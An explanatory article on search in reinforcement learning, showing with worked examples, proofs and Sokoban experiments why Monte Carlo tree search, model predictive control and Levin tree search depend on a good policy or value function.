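# Why tree search needs a good policy or value function in hard environments

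## Search, policies and value functions

Search, or planning, means choosing an action by first trying out sequences of actions in a model of the world. A chess program searches when it works through moves, replies and counter-replies before it plays. A robot controller searches when it simulates a few hundred arm movements and carries out the best one. Search programs have beaten human world champions at checkers, chess and Go, and companies use search in logistics and chemical synthesis.

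These programs rarely use search alone. A policy proposes which moves to try, and a value function estimates how good a position is at the point where the search stops. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran a long series of experiments on what search contributes to MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. They concluded that search in hard environments does not work without a good policy or value function, even when the program's model of the world is exact.

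### A lock with ten buttons

One of the simplest environments where search goes wrong resembles a lock with ten buttons and a code ten presses long. Each correct press moves the lock one step closer to opening, and a wrong press jams it permanently. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) analyses an environment of this kind, called the "absorbing N-chain".

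Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, has standard terms for such problems. The *state* is the program's situation, which here is either the number of correct presses so far or "jammed", making twelve states. An *action* is a choice open to the program, and here there are ten. The *reward* is a number the program receives after each action. The press that opens the lock earns 1 and every other press earns 0. A *model* is anything that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. A program may have an exact model, called a *simulator*, such as the rules of chess, or it may have to learn a model from experience, which introduces errors.

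The program tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten correct presses in a row earn a return of $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$, since the only reward comes nine steps after the first press. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one interpretation of $\gamma$, in which the whole interaction has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at every step.

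### Why not try everything?

With $A$ actions per step, there are $A^d$ plans of $d$ steps. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of available moves at around 35 in the middle of a chess game and around 200 in Go.

| | Actions per step | Plans 3 steps long | Plans 10 steps long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 10 | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Chess | 35 | 42,875 | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
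| Go | 200 | 8 million | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ |

Ten moves is a small part of a Go game, which lasts about 250. When randomness means one action can lead to several states, the tree branches on outcomes as well as choices, and the computation needed for a full search rises to the order of $(S \times A)^d$, where $S$ is the number of states.

Sampling plans at random instead of listing them does not solve the problem. Only one of the $A^n$ possible plans consists of $n$ correct presses, so the chance that $m$ random plans include it is $1-(1-1/A^n)^m$. Chang and colleagues calculate that with ten actions and 1,000 plans, this chance is about 63% for a search three steps deep and one in ten million at ten steps.

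### Policies and value functions

Two kinds of knowledge could spare the program this lottery. A *policy* is a rule for acting: it gives a probability to each action in each state. A *value function* estimates the return that a program will collect from a state, or from an action taken in that state, if it follows some policy from then on. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

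The subscript matters because a state's value depends on the policy. The untouched lock has a value of 0.91 under the best possible policy, but about $10^{-10}$ under a policy that presses buttons at random.

A program that knew the optimal values exactly would hardly need to search. It could look one press ahead, find that nine of the ten buttons lead to a state worth 0, and press the other one. Chang and colleagues make the same point about their chain. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, describe planning in general as a loop that estimates the value of the current policy, then uses those values to improve the policy. Repeating this loop over all states eventually produces an optimal policy, but that is infeasible in chess, which has an estimated $10^{47}$ states, or Go, which has $10^{170}$. Programs instead learn an approximate policy and an approximate value function,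 usually with a neural network, and search from the current state to make up for some of the error.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations from the current state and sending more of them down branches that have looked good so far. For every state $s$ in the tree and every action $a$, the program stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, the mean return $Q(s,a)$ of the simulations that took that action, and a *policy prior* $P(s,a)$, the probability that the learned policy gives to the action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the version that MuZero uses.

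For example, suppose two simulations have already run on the lock, both starting with the correct first button. The first returned 0.5, and the second returned 0 because its next press jammed the lock. The prior probability is 0.28 for the correct first button and 0.08 for each wrong one. The third simulation now starts.

*Selection.* At each state it passes through, beginning at the root (the current state), the simulation takes the action with the highest score under the pUCT rule:

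$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\; c \,\right]$$

$$c = c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is higher for actions that have done well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus proportional to the prior, so a button with a prior of 0.28 starts with 3.5 times the bonus of a button with 0.08. The square root grows with every visit to the state, while the denominator grows only with visits to this action, so the bonus of a neglected action grows until the search tries it. MuZero sets $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, so $c$ grows only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 visits.

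At the root, the correct button scores $0.25 + 0.28 \times \sqrt{2}/3 \times 1.25 \approx 0.415$. Each wrong button scores $0.08 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.25 \approx 0.14$. The simulation takes the correct one. In the next state the correct button scores 0.35, the untried wrong buttons 0.10, and the wrong button that jammed the lock last time 0.05. Correct again. (MuZero also rescales $Q$ to run from 0 to 1 across the tree. The arithmetic here leaves that out.)

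*Expansion.* The second correct press leads to a state that is not yet in the tree. The program calls the model once, gets the new state and a reward of 0, adds the state to the tree and computes a prior for its ten actions.

*Leaf evaluation.* The new state is a *leaf*, a state at the edge of the tree, and is still eight presses from the reward. The program uses the value function to estimate the leaf's value, say 0.70, instead of playing out those presses (the true optimal value is $0.99^7 \approx 0.93$). Older MCTS programs used a *rollout*, in which they played on from the leaf, often at random, and recorded the result. On the lock, a random rollout from this leaf has a one in a hundred million chance of success.

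The backup step passes the estimate back up the path, discounting it once per step, which gives 0.693 for the second press and 0.686 for the first. At the root, the correct button's mean return rises from 0.25 to 0.395 and its visit count from 2 to 3.

When the *search budget*, the number of simulations allowed for one decision, runs out, the program picks an action according to the visit counts at the root. The prior decides which branches get simulations, which controls how broad the tree becomes. The value function estimates the return from the leaf onward, so it controls how deep the tree must go. The older rule UCT, which has no prior, first tries every action once in each state it visits. In a typical Go position, this takes 200 simulations before the search can repeat a promising move. MuZero's budget was 800 simulations per move.

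### Model predictive control

Tree search suits problems with a small number of distinct actions. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot joint, the usual method is model predictive control (MPC). The program looks for a short sequence of actions with a high predicted return, executes the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. The score of a sequence is the sum of its predicted rewards plus the discounted value of its final state, so the value function estimates the return beyond the planned steps, as it does at an MCTS leaf. TD-MPC2, a 2024 algorithm of this kind, plans three steps ahead and draws its first candidate sequences partly from a learned policy and partly at random. MPC chooses the whole sequence without regard to what the program will observe along the way, which can lower the return in a random environment, though replanning at every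 step limits the loss. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning*, the best fixed sequence earns 20, while a planner that can react after the first step earns 30.

### The claim and the argument for it

In the discussion section of their 2021 paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Hamrick and colleagues write that even when the model is exact, "search in challenging environments is ineffective without a strong value function or policy". This wording means that search needs at least one of the two, but not that one alone is enough. The same paper reports that a search with a value function but no policy prior did very badly.

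Hamrick and colleagues concluded from experiments that tree search needs a good policy or value function in hard environments. A general argument for this claim needs four premises, some better supported than others.

1. The cost of unguided search grows exponentially with the distance to informative reward. On the lock, an even chance of finding $n$ correct presses takes about $0.69 \times 10^n$ random plans, so every further step multiplies the bill by ten. The word "informative" carries a lot of weight here. A lock that paid a small reward for each correct press would be easy however long its code, because ten tries would settle each step. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) makes this precise. It proves bounds that are exponential only in an "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps of exhaustive lookahead that a problem needs when random rollouts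 judge the leaves. In most of the environments it examines, that number is far smaller than the length of an episode.

2. Search budgets are far smaller than that cost. MuZero's 800 simulations do not even cover every move and reply in chess, of which there are $35^2 = 1{,}225$. Hamrick and colleagues used between 10 and 150 simulations per decision. Bigger computers help slowly: a hundred times more simulations buys about 1.3 extra moves of full lookahead in chess and 0.9 in Go.

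3. Only guidance closes the gap. Read literally, this is false, and the lock itself is a counterexample. It has just twelve states. A search that remembers the states it has seen, and never expands one twice, opens the lock after about a hundred calls to the model. The count $A^d$ is a count of sequences, and many sequences end in the same state. This escape closes when the distinct states run to $10^{47}$. Another tool, branch and bound, discards a branch once it provably cannot beat the best one found, but it needs upper and lower bounds on the value of a state, and those are guidance too. Early Go programs relied on hand-written rules that cut the 200 moves down to a few plausible ones. So the premise holds for large state spaces, provided that "guidance" includes what people write by hand.

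4. More search does not repair weak guidance. A theorem seems to contradict this, since MCTS converges to the optimal policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. The premise has to be about budgets that somebody can pay. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, show how bad the wait can be. In their example, an early exit pays a decent reward and the best reward lies at the far end of a chain of depth $D$. The selection rule of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, and of its descendants can there build up a regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing best) that grows as an exponential of an exponential in $D$. They note a way out: an algorithm that never revisits finished branches escapes the bound. Errors in the value function are a separate problem. A search that picks the highest estimate will, the more leaves it examines,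 tend to land on one whose estimate is too high, and this *overestimation* can make a longer search worse than a shorter one.

I would put most of the weight on the first two premises, which are close to arithmetic.

Hamrick and colleagues argue that search fails in new situations if the policy and value function fail there, but that if they succeed, it is unclear whether the program needs a model at all. Go seems to fall between these two cases. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept getting stronger at Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with, so its policy and value function were good enough to guide a long search but still left room for search to improve its play.

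### Three ways to be ineffective

"Ineffective" can mean that search finds nothing. On the ten-press lock, even with a perfect model, almost every simulated plan returns 0 when search has no guidance, so all the buttons look alike and the program does no better than pressing one at random.

Search can also make worse decisions than the policy would have made on its own. Hamrick and colleagues saw this when they replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search that ignored the prior. The effect persists in newer algorithms. When Chang and colleagues added MPC to a strong 2025 algorithm that normally acts without search, its scores fell in 16 of 17 control tasks.

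Search can also add nothing because the policy is already good. In 2019, MuZero played Atari video games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to taking moves straight from the policy. The search may still have been useful earlier, during training.

Comparing the policy alone with the search at several budgets separates these cases. A search that finds nothing scores like a random player until the budget passes some threshold. A harmful search scores below the policy, often by more as the budget grows. A redundant search scores about the same as the policy. The claim that search needs a good policy or value function concerns the first two cases, where guidance is missing or wrong. In the redundant case, the guidance is already good enough that search adds little. Averages over many environments can hide these differences, because gains in one game can cancel losses in another.

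## How the policy prior sets the cost of search

In MCTS, the selection formula combines the policy prior with mean returns and visit counts, so it is hard to isolate how the quality of the prior affects the amount of search. This is easy in Levin tree search, which uses only a policy, with no value function. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* for single-player, deterministic puzzles with an exact model. The program has to reach a goal state, which it recognises only on arrival, and it gets no rewards along the way. The algorithm guarantees an upper bound on the number of node expansions that depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to the moves of a solution.

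### Depth divided by probability

The *path probability* $\pi(n)$ of a node $n$ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each action on the way from the root to $n$. The depth $d(n)$ is the number of those actions. Levin tree search keeps a list of the nodes it could expand next and always takes the one with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(n) = \frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}$$

Expanding a node puts its children on the list. The search stops when the node it takes is a goal.

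Suppose every state offers two actions, and the policy always gives probability 0.9 to "left" and 0.1 to "right". One step left has a cost of $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$, two steps left have a cost of $2/0.81 \approx 2.5$, and one step right has a cost of 10. The search therefore starts by going left repeatedly. Five lefts have a cost of 8.5 and six have a cost of 11.3, so after five lefts the search goes back to the root and tries the single step right.

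A simpler rule would expand the most probable node first and ignore depth. Orseau and colleagues give a small tree on which that rule fails. The root has two children, each with probability 1/2. The left child leads to an endless corridor in which every state has only one action, so every state there keeps a path probability of 1/2. The tree below the right child keeps forking in two, so every state there has a path probability of at most 1/4. A search that goes by probability alone follows the corridor forever and misses a goal at depth 3 on the right. If the search instead ranks nodes by depth divided by path probability, the corridor states cost 2, 4, 6 and so on, while the goal costs $3/(1/8) = 24$, so the search reaches it after at most 12 steps of corridor.

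If the policy depends only on the current state, Levin tree search also skips any state it has already expanded by a path at least as probable. On the ten-button lock, which has twelve states, the search therefore finishes in about a dozen expansions even with a uniform prior.

### The ceiling and its proof

Let $n^*$ be the goal node with the lowest cost. The number of expansions $N$ satisfies

$$N \le 1 + \frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}$$

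where the 1 stands for the root. The proof takes four steps.

1. A child always costs more than its parent, because its depth is greater and its probability is no higher. So the search expands nodes in order of cost. When it reaches the cheapest goal, whose cost we can call $c$, every node it has expanded costs at most $c$.
2. Take the tips of the tree that the search has built. A tip at depth $d$ with path probability $\pi$ has $d/\pi \le c$, which is the same as $d \le c\,\pi$.
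3. Every node except the root lies on the path to some tip, and the path to a tip at depth $d$ has $d$ such nodes. The number of nodes is therefore at most the sum of the tips' depths. By step 2, that sum is at most $c$ times the sum of the tips' probabilities.
4. Those probabilities add up to at most 1. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, picture a litre of water poured in at the root. Every fork divides the water, and however the tree forks, no more than a litre arrives at the tips. So the total is at most $c$.

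The proof does not depend on the number of actions. A game with 200 moves per turn takes no more search than a puzzle with four, provided the policy puts the same probability on the right moves. A larger branching factor increases the search only when the policy can't tell which moves are good and has to spread its probability across many of them. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same cost and upper bound to search in which the steps are text written by a language model.

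In the worst case, a cleverer search can get little more out of the same policy. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, proved that for every policy and every search algorithm there are puzzles that take the algorithm at least $(d-2)/\pi$ expansions. In their construction, the root opens onto several corridors, to which the policy can assign any probabilities. The algorithm explores in any order until it has entered every corridor, and then the puzzle's designer stops it. For each corridor, the designer divides the distance covered by the corridor's probability. The designer then finds the corridor with the smallest ratio $r$ and places the goal two steps beyond the point the algorithm reached there, so $r = (d-2)/\pi$. In every corridor the algorithm has covered at least $r$ times that corridor's probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it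 has already made at least $r$ expansions without finding the goal.

The trap works only because the designer places the goal after watching the search. On a particular puzzle, a program that knows something beyond the policy can do far better. But Orseau and colleagues showed in 2023 that Levin tree search itself cannot fall very far below its upper bound on expansions. If it skips no repeated states, it expands at least that bound divided by roughly the number of actions times the average depth of the tree.

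### A solution of thirty steps

The table gives the upper bound on node expansions for four policies on a puzzle with four actions per state and a single solution, thirty steps long. The last column uses a refinement from *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024), which replaces $d/\pi$ with the sum of $1/\pi$ over all the nodes on the path. This removes most of the double counting in step 3 of the proof, which counts a shared ancestor once for every tip below it.

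| Probability of the right action | Path probability | Ceiling, $d/\pi$ | Refined ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 at every step (uniform prior) | $8.7 \times 10^{-19}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 0.5 at every step | $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 0.9 at every step | 0.042 | about 700 | about 230 |
| 0.9, except one step at 0.001 | $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 640,000 | 21,000 to 203,000 |

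With the uniform prior, the search could take almost fifty years on a machine that expands a billion nodes per second, even by the refined count. Doubling the probability of the right action from 0.25 to 0.5 divides the search time by about a billion.

The third row shows that a policy can be much too weak to play alone and still be strong enough to guide a search, which bears on what Hamrick and colleagues mean by a "strong" policy. A policy that gives the right action probability 0.9 at every step would solve this puzzle only about 4% of the time without search. A search that follows the same policy needs at most 700 expansions, fewer than the 800 simulations MuZero used for a single move.

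In the fourth row a single step goes wrong. In logarithms the ceiling is a sum:

$$\log_2 \frac{d}{\pi} = \log_2 d + \sum_{t=1}^{d} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the right action at step $t$. Every step adds its own charge in bits, and every bit doubles the search. A step at 0.9 adds 0.15 bits, a step at 0.5 adds one, a uniform step adds two, and a step at 0.001 adds ten. One confident mistake therefore costs as much as lowering eleven or twelve other steps from 0.9 to 0.5. Scored by how often its favourite action is correct, the fourth policy gets 29 out of 30, and its search is still 900 times more expensive.

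The refined ceiling also depends on where the mistake falls. It is about 21,000 if the mistake is on the last step and about 203,000 if it is on the first, because an early mistake makes the rest of the path improbable too, and each node on it adds to the search effort.

By the same formula, the guarantee applies to a budget of $B$ expansions and a solution of $d$ steps only if the policy gives the right actions a geometric mean probability of at least $(d/B)^{1/d}$. A 30-step solution requires 0.90 with 800 expansions, 0.71 with a million, and 0.56 with a billion. A 100-step solution requires 0.91 even with a million. More hardware can therefore make up for a mediocre policy to some extent, but less so as solutions get longer.

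### A thousand levels of Sokoban

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked spots in a small warehouse. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The 2018 test used 1,000 computer-generated levels on a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes. The policy was a neural network trained on other levels for 3.5 billion steps with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An exhaustive search of a single level with that many steps would only reach a depth of 16, and the solutions averaged about 40 moves.

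| Method | Levels solved | Node expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Levin tree search, uniform prior, at most 100,000 expansions per level | 88 | 94.4 million |
| One sampled attempt per level | about 669 | 0.09 million |
| Up to 200 sampled attempts per level | about 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search, learned policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
| Levin tree search, learned policy with 1% noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
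| LAMA | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

LAMA is a general-purpose planner that has no learned policy and guides its search with an estimate of the distance to the goal. It needed about half as many expansions in total as Levin tree search, but a few levels accounted for most of Levin tree search's expansions. Orseau and colleagues report that the easiest 950 levels took Levin tree search fewer than 160,000 expansions, about 168 each. By the 998th level its running total was 2.7 million, against 3.1 million for LAMA. The last two levels took another 3.9 million, well over half of its total.

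The likely cause is how the network was trained. It made one attempt at each level during training and ended up solving about 65% of them, so it never learned from solutions to the harder ones. On a hard level, it probably gave several of the right moves tiny probabilities, which multiply along the path to the solution. The effect of the noise fits this explanation. Adding 1% of uniform probability at every step keeps the probability of any action from getting close to zero. This slightly increased the search needed on the easier levels but reduced it so much on the hardest ones that the total fell by 1.6 million node expansions.

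A 2017 MCTS system by Racanière and colleagues solved 87% of similar levels with about 30 million expansions. The comparison with Levin tree search is rough, because the MCTS system had to choose a move after every 500 expansions, while Levin tree search could solve the whole level before moving.

The upper limit on Levin tree search's expansions is computed from the policy's probabilities, so the policy can be trained to lower that limit directly. Orseau and Lelis did this in 2021 without changing the search. They weighted each solved puzzle by the number of expansions it had taken, so most of the training went to the hard puzzles. Levin tree search then solved 1,000 Sokoban levels with about 2,640 expansions each, down from 6,600. A search with an AlphaGo-style selection rule, given the same training time, solved 229 levels.

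In the same 2021 experiments, Levin tree search with a neural network policy solved only 9 of 1,000 test puzzles on the 24-tile sliding puzzle. Two years later, Orseau and colleagues kept the search, the number of training puzzles and the starting budget, but replaced the network with many small predictors that each see only a few tiles. The program multiplies their predictions, so a single low prediction can rule out a move. With this policy, the search solved all 1,000 puzzles at an average of 5,667 expansions, which is strong evidence that the policy determines how much search is needed. It also solved scrambled Rubik's cubes in about 500 expansions, compared with some 600,000 for an earlier system that looks for near-shortest solutions.

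### When many paths lead to a solution

The ceiling depends only on the solution that gives the lowest bound, and Levin tree search can waste a lot of work when there are many others. Suppose that one in a thousand of the $4^{30}$ action sequences in the thirty-step puzzle is a solution, and that all solutions are thirty steps long. With a uniform prior, Levin tree search has to expand every shorter sequence before it completes one of length thirty, which takes almost $4 \times 10^{17}$ expansions. Drawing random sequences of thirty actions finds a solution after only a thousand tries on average, or 30,000 expansions.

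Sampling pays for the *combined* probability of all the solutions. If $\pi^+$ is that combined probability and $d$ the length of an attempt, the expected cost is at most $d/\pi^+$. The catch is the length. Attempts that are too short never succeed, and attempts that are too long waste steps. Orseau and colleagues deal with this in a second algorithm, LubyTS, named after the computer scientist Michael Luby. It draws attempts of lengths 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, so that short attempts are common and long ones keep turning up. Its expected cost is at most

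$$d + \frac{d}{\pi^+}\left(\log_2 \frac{d}{\pi^+} + 6.1\right)$$

for whichever depth $d$ makes this smallest, where $\pi^+$ now covers all solutions of up to $d$ steps. In the example this gives about 630,000, so not knowing the right length costs up to 21 times as much as knowing it. Sampling also needs almost no memory, since it stores one path at a time, while Levin tree search has to store every node it expands.

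If there is only one solution, Levin tree search has the advantage over LubyTS, because LubyTS's random attempts repeat each other and cannot skip states that an earlier attempt has visited. On Sokoban, LubyTS never solved 90% of the levels. Its best run without noise solved about 884 levels with 11.5 million expansions. Some of its solutions took thousands of moves, while the longest from Levin tree search took 106.

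### Insurance against a bad policy

A policy that gives the right action a probability of zero leaves Levin tree search without any ceiling at all. The usual protection is to mix the policy with the uniform one at every step:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{A}$$

With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every action has a probability of at least 0.0025. If the policy gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at all thirty steps, mixing raises the ceiling only modestly, from about 700 to 880. If the right action's probability is 0.001 at one of those steps, mixing lowers the ceiling from 640,000 to about 225,000. If it is one in a billion at that step, mixing lowers the ceiling from 640 billion to about 310,000.

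Mixing the policy with a uniform one, weighted by $\varepsilon$, protects the search well against one confident mistake but poorly against several. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each mistake can still multiply the search by up to 400, and three of them in thirty steps raise the upper bound to about 40 billion. The mixing also raises the bound more on longer paths, by a factor of about 1,900 over a thousand steps, even if the policy gives every right action a probability of 1. The 2018 paper suggests lowering $\varepsilon$ as the path gets longer, so that this factor grows only polynomially with length. Orseau and colleagues used a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 in their 2023 experiments.

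Another option is to mix whole paths by averaging their probabilities under two policies. Each node then has at least half the probability that the better policy gives it, so the search takes at most twice as much work as it would with that policy alone. With $K$ policies, it takes at most $K$ times as much. This is useful when several learned policies are available and it isn't clear which one suits the puzzle. Adding the uniform prior as a safeguard helps little on a long solution, because a bound of twice $10^{18}$ is still too large to be useful.

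### Starting again from a promising node

Another weakness, which mixing cannot fix, is that path probability never goes up. Suppose the policy gives little useful guidance for fifteen steps and the search then happens to push a box onto its spot. Even after this progress, the policy can at best give the next action a probability of 1, which leaves the path with the full penalty from its earlier steps.

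In their 2024 paper, Orseau and colleagues give the example of a tree that branches in two at every node and has one solution at depth 100. At depth 50 there are 1,000 marked nodes, and the solution lies below one of them. Finding the marked nodes first and then searching below each takes around $2 \times 10^{18}$ steps in total. Levin tree search needs about $6 \times 10^{29}$ steps, even with the best policy for this problem.

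Their remedy, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every node of the tree, counting depth and probability from that node onward. A function called the *rerooter* gives each node a weight, and the searches share the expansions in proportion to these weights. The searches don't have to run as separate programs, because √LTS can expand nodes from a single list, lowest cost first. To compute a node's cost, it measures the cost from each ancestor, divides by that ancestor's weight, and takes the lowest result.

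The guarantee changes accordingly. Cut the path to the solution into subtasks at any nodes $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_m$, where $n_1$ is the root and $n_m$ the solution. Let $w_i$ be the weight of $n_i$, $W$ the total weight of all nodes expanded before the solution, and $C_i$ the refined ceiling for getting from $n_i$ to $n_{i+1}$. Then

$$N \le \max_{i}\; \frac{W}{w_i}\, C_i$$

In plain Levin tree search, the numbers of expansions for the subtasks multiply. Here only the largest one counts, times the factor $W/w_i$. The thirty-step solution with probability 0.5 on every right action had a refined ceiling of 2.1 billion expansions. If the rerooter gives weight 1 only to the root and to two milestones on the path, at steps 10 and 20, each subtask takes at most 2,047 expansions and the ceiling drops to about 6,100. If it also gives weight 1 to a thousand false milestones, the ceiling is about two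 million, still about a thousand times lower than 2.1 billion.

If a poor rerooter gives full weight to every node, $W$ grows as fast as the number of nodes searched, and √LTS may never reach the solution. The 2024 paper fixes this by dividing each weight by the total of the weights so far, which makes √LTS at most a logarithmic factor worse than plain Levin tree search. The paper also gives a lower bound showing that some slowdown is unavoidable, because no algorithm can tell false milestones from true ones without searching below them.

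It also works through one Sokoban level, with a nearly uniform policy and a hand-written rerooter that gives weight to nodes where a box has just landed on its spot. The upper bound for plain Levin tree search was 196 million steps, while √LTS solved the level in 1,853. The comparison somewhat favors √LTS, because it sets an upper bound against an actual count and the researchers designed the level to show off the method.

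They left open where the weights should come from in practice. Another line of work had tried to build the subtasks into the policy itself. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) starts from the observation that an untrained policy solves almost nothing and that programs usually discard the failed searches. The method uses the failed search trees to learn which intermediate states are worth aiming for and how to reach them. It then blends the results into a single policy, so the original ceiling still holds.

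*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first rerooters that need no hand-written milestones. One groups the states seen so far into clusters with many connections inside and few between them, such as the rooms of a building. It gives nodes in smaller clusters more weight, which draws the search into newly entered rooms. Another uses a learned estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. A third adds the two weights, and the paper proves that on each subtask this combination does about as well as the better of its parts, as long as neither part dominates the total.

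On held-out puzzles in CraftWorld, a game of gathering materials and crafting items, the combined rerooter needed 1,348 expansions on average, compared with 306,224 for plain Levin tree search. In BoulderDash, a game of collecting diamonds behind locked doors, plain Levin tree search solved 10 of 100 levels, while the combined rerooter solved all 100 with about 93 expansions each. On Sokoban, the combined rerooter made little difference (1,736 expansions, compared with 1,914 for plain Levin tree search), and each rerooter on its own did worse than no rerooting. Tuero and colleagues suspect this is because Sokoban's states do not fall into clear clusters.

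The large gaps are partly due to differences between the policies. Each method learned from the puzzles it solved, and those that ran out of training time were tested with networks that had learned very little. The distance estimate also accounts for some of the gain. A search that used such an estimate but no policy needed 1,888 expansions in CraftWorld, while rerooting by clusters, which has no distance estimate, needed 8,803.

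## What a value function adds to search, and what it cannot replace

Levin tree search gets no information about a branch until it reaches a goal, so it has to search to the full length of the solution. A value function lets a search stop earlier. If the program has a state's exact value, it does not need to build the tree below that state, because doing so would only produce the same number. On the ten-button lock, exact values would let the search stop after three presses and compare a thousand plans instead of ten billion, and it would still choose the same button.

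Learned value functions are never exact, so it matters how much wrong estimates at the leaves hurt performance and how much of that loss a deeper search recovers.

### The guarantee for looking h steps ahead

Suppose the estimate $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value $V^*$ in every state, and the model is exact. The program considers everything it could do over the next $h$ steps, scores each possibility by its rewards plus the discounted $\hat V$ of the last state, takes the first action of the best one, and then plans again. One layer of this search turns a value function $V$ into a new one, $TV$:

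$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The loss from acting on $\hat V$ then follows in four steps.

1. Looking $h$ steps ahead with $\hat V$ gives the same choice as looking one step ahead with $T^{h-1}\hat V$, as Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The lower $h-1$ layers only serve to improve the leaf values.
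2. Each layer shrinks the worst error by a factor of $\gamma$. If two value functions differ by at most $x$ in every state, the scores they give to an action differ by at most $\gamma x$, and so do the highest scores. Since $TV^* = V^*$, the estimate $T^{h-1}\hat V$ is within $\gamma^{h-1}\varepsilon$ of $V^*$.
3. In the top layer, the score of each action is therefore off by at most $\gamma^h\varepsilon$. A worse action can win only if its score is too high or the best action's score is too low, so one decision loses at most $2\gamma^h\varepsilon$.
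4. The program may lose that much at every decision. Discounting adds these losses up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ times the loss at one.

$$V^*(s) - V_{\pi_h}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^h\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves the shrinking in step 2, and *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on model predictive control, gives the final formula for $h=1$.

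The table applies the formula with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its third column gives the guarantee from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) for a program that carries out all $h$ steps before it plans again. With an exact model and an exhaustive search, that guarantee is $2\gamma^h\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^h)$.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest loss, planning again at every step | Largest loss, carrying out the whole plan | Plans to compare, 10 actions |
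|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198ε | 198ε | 10 |
| 5 | 190ε | 39ε | 100,000 |
| 50 | 121ε | 3.1ε | $10^{50}$ |

Extending lookahead from one step to fifty lowers the bound on the loss by 39% but multiplies the number of plans by $10^{49}$. Halving the bound through search alone takes 69 more steps of lookahead. Halving the value function's error also halves the bound, with no extra search.

It looks odd that planning again at every step has the worse guarantee, but the difference is real. Picture a road with a toll gate at every step and a free side road at every gate. All the side roads are worth exactly 0, so the best thing to do is to turn off at the first gate. Now let the value function overrate the spot $h-1$ steps down each side road by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the next spot by $\varepsilon$. Turning off at once scores $-\gamma^h\varepsilon$. Paying one toll and taking the *next* side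 road scores $+\gamma^h\varepsilon$ minus the toll. If the toll is slightly less than $2\gamma^h\varepsilon$, the program pays it. At the next gate it faces the same comparison and pays again, and it never turns off. Its tolls add up to almost exactly the limit in the formula, so nobody can prove a better one without further assumptions. A program that stuck to its first plan would have paid once. (In practice planning again usually helps, because models are wrong and environments are random.)

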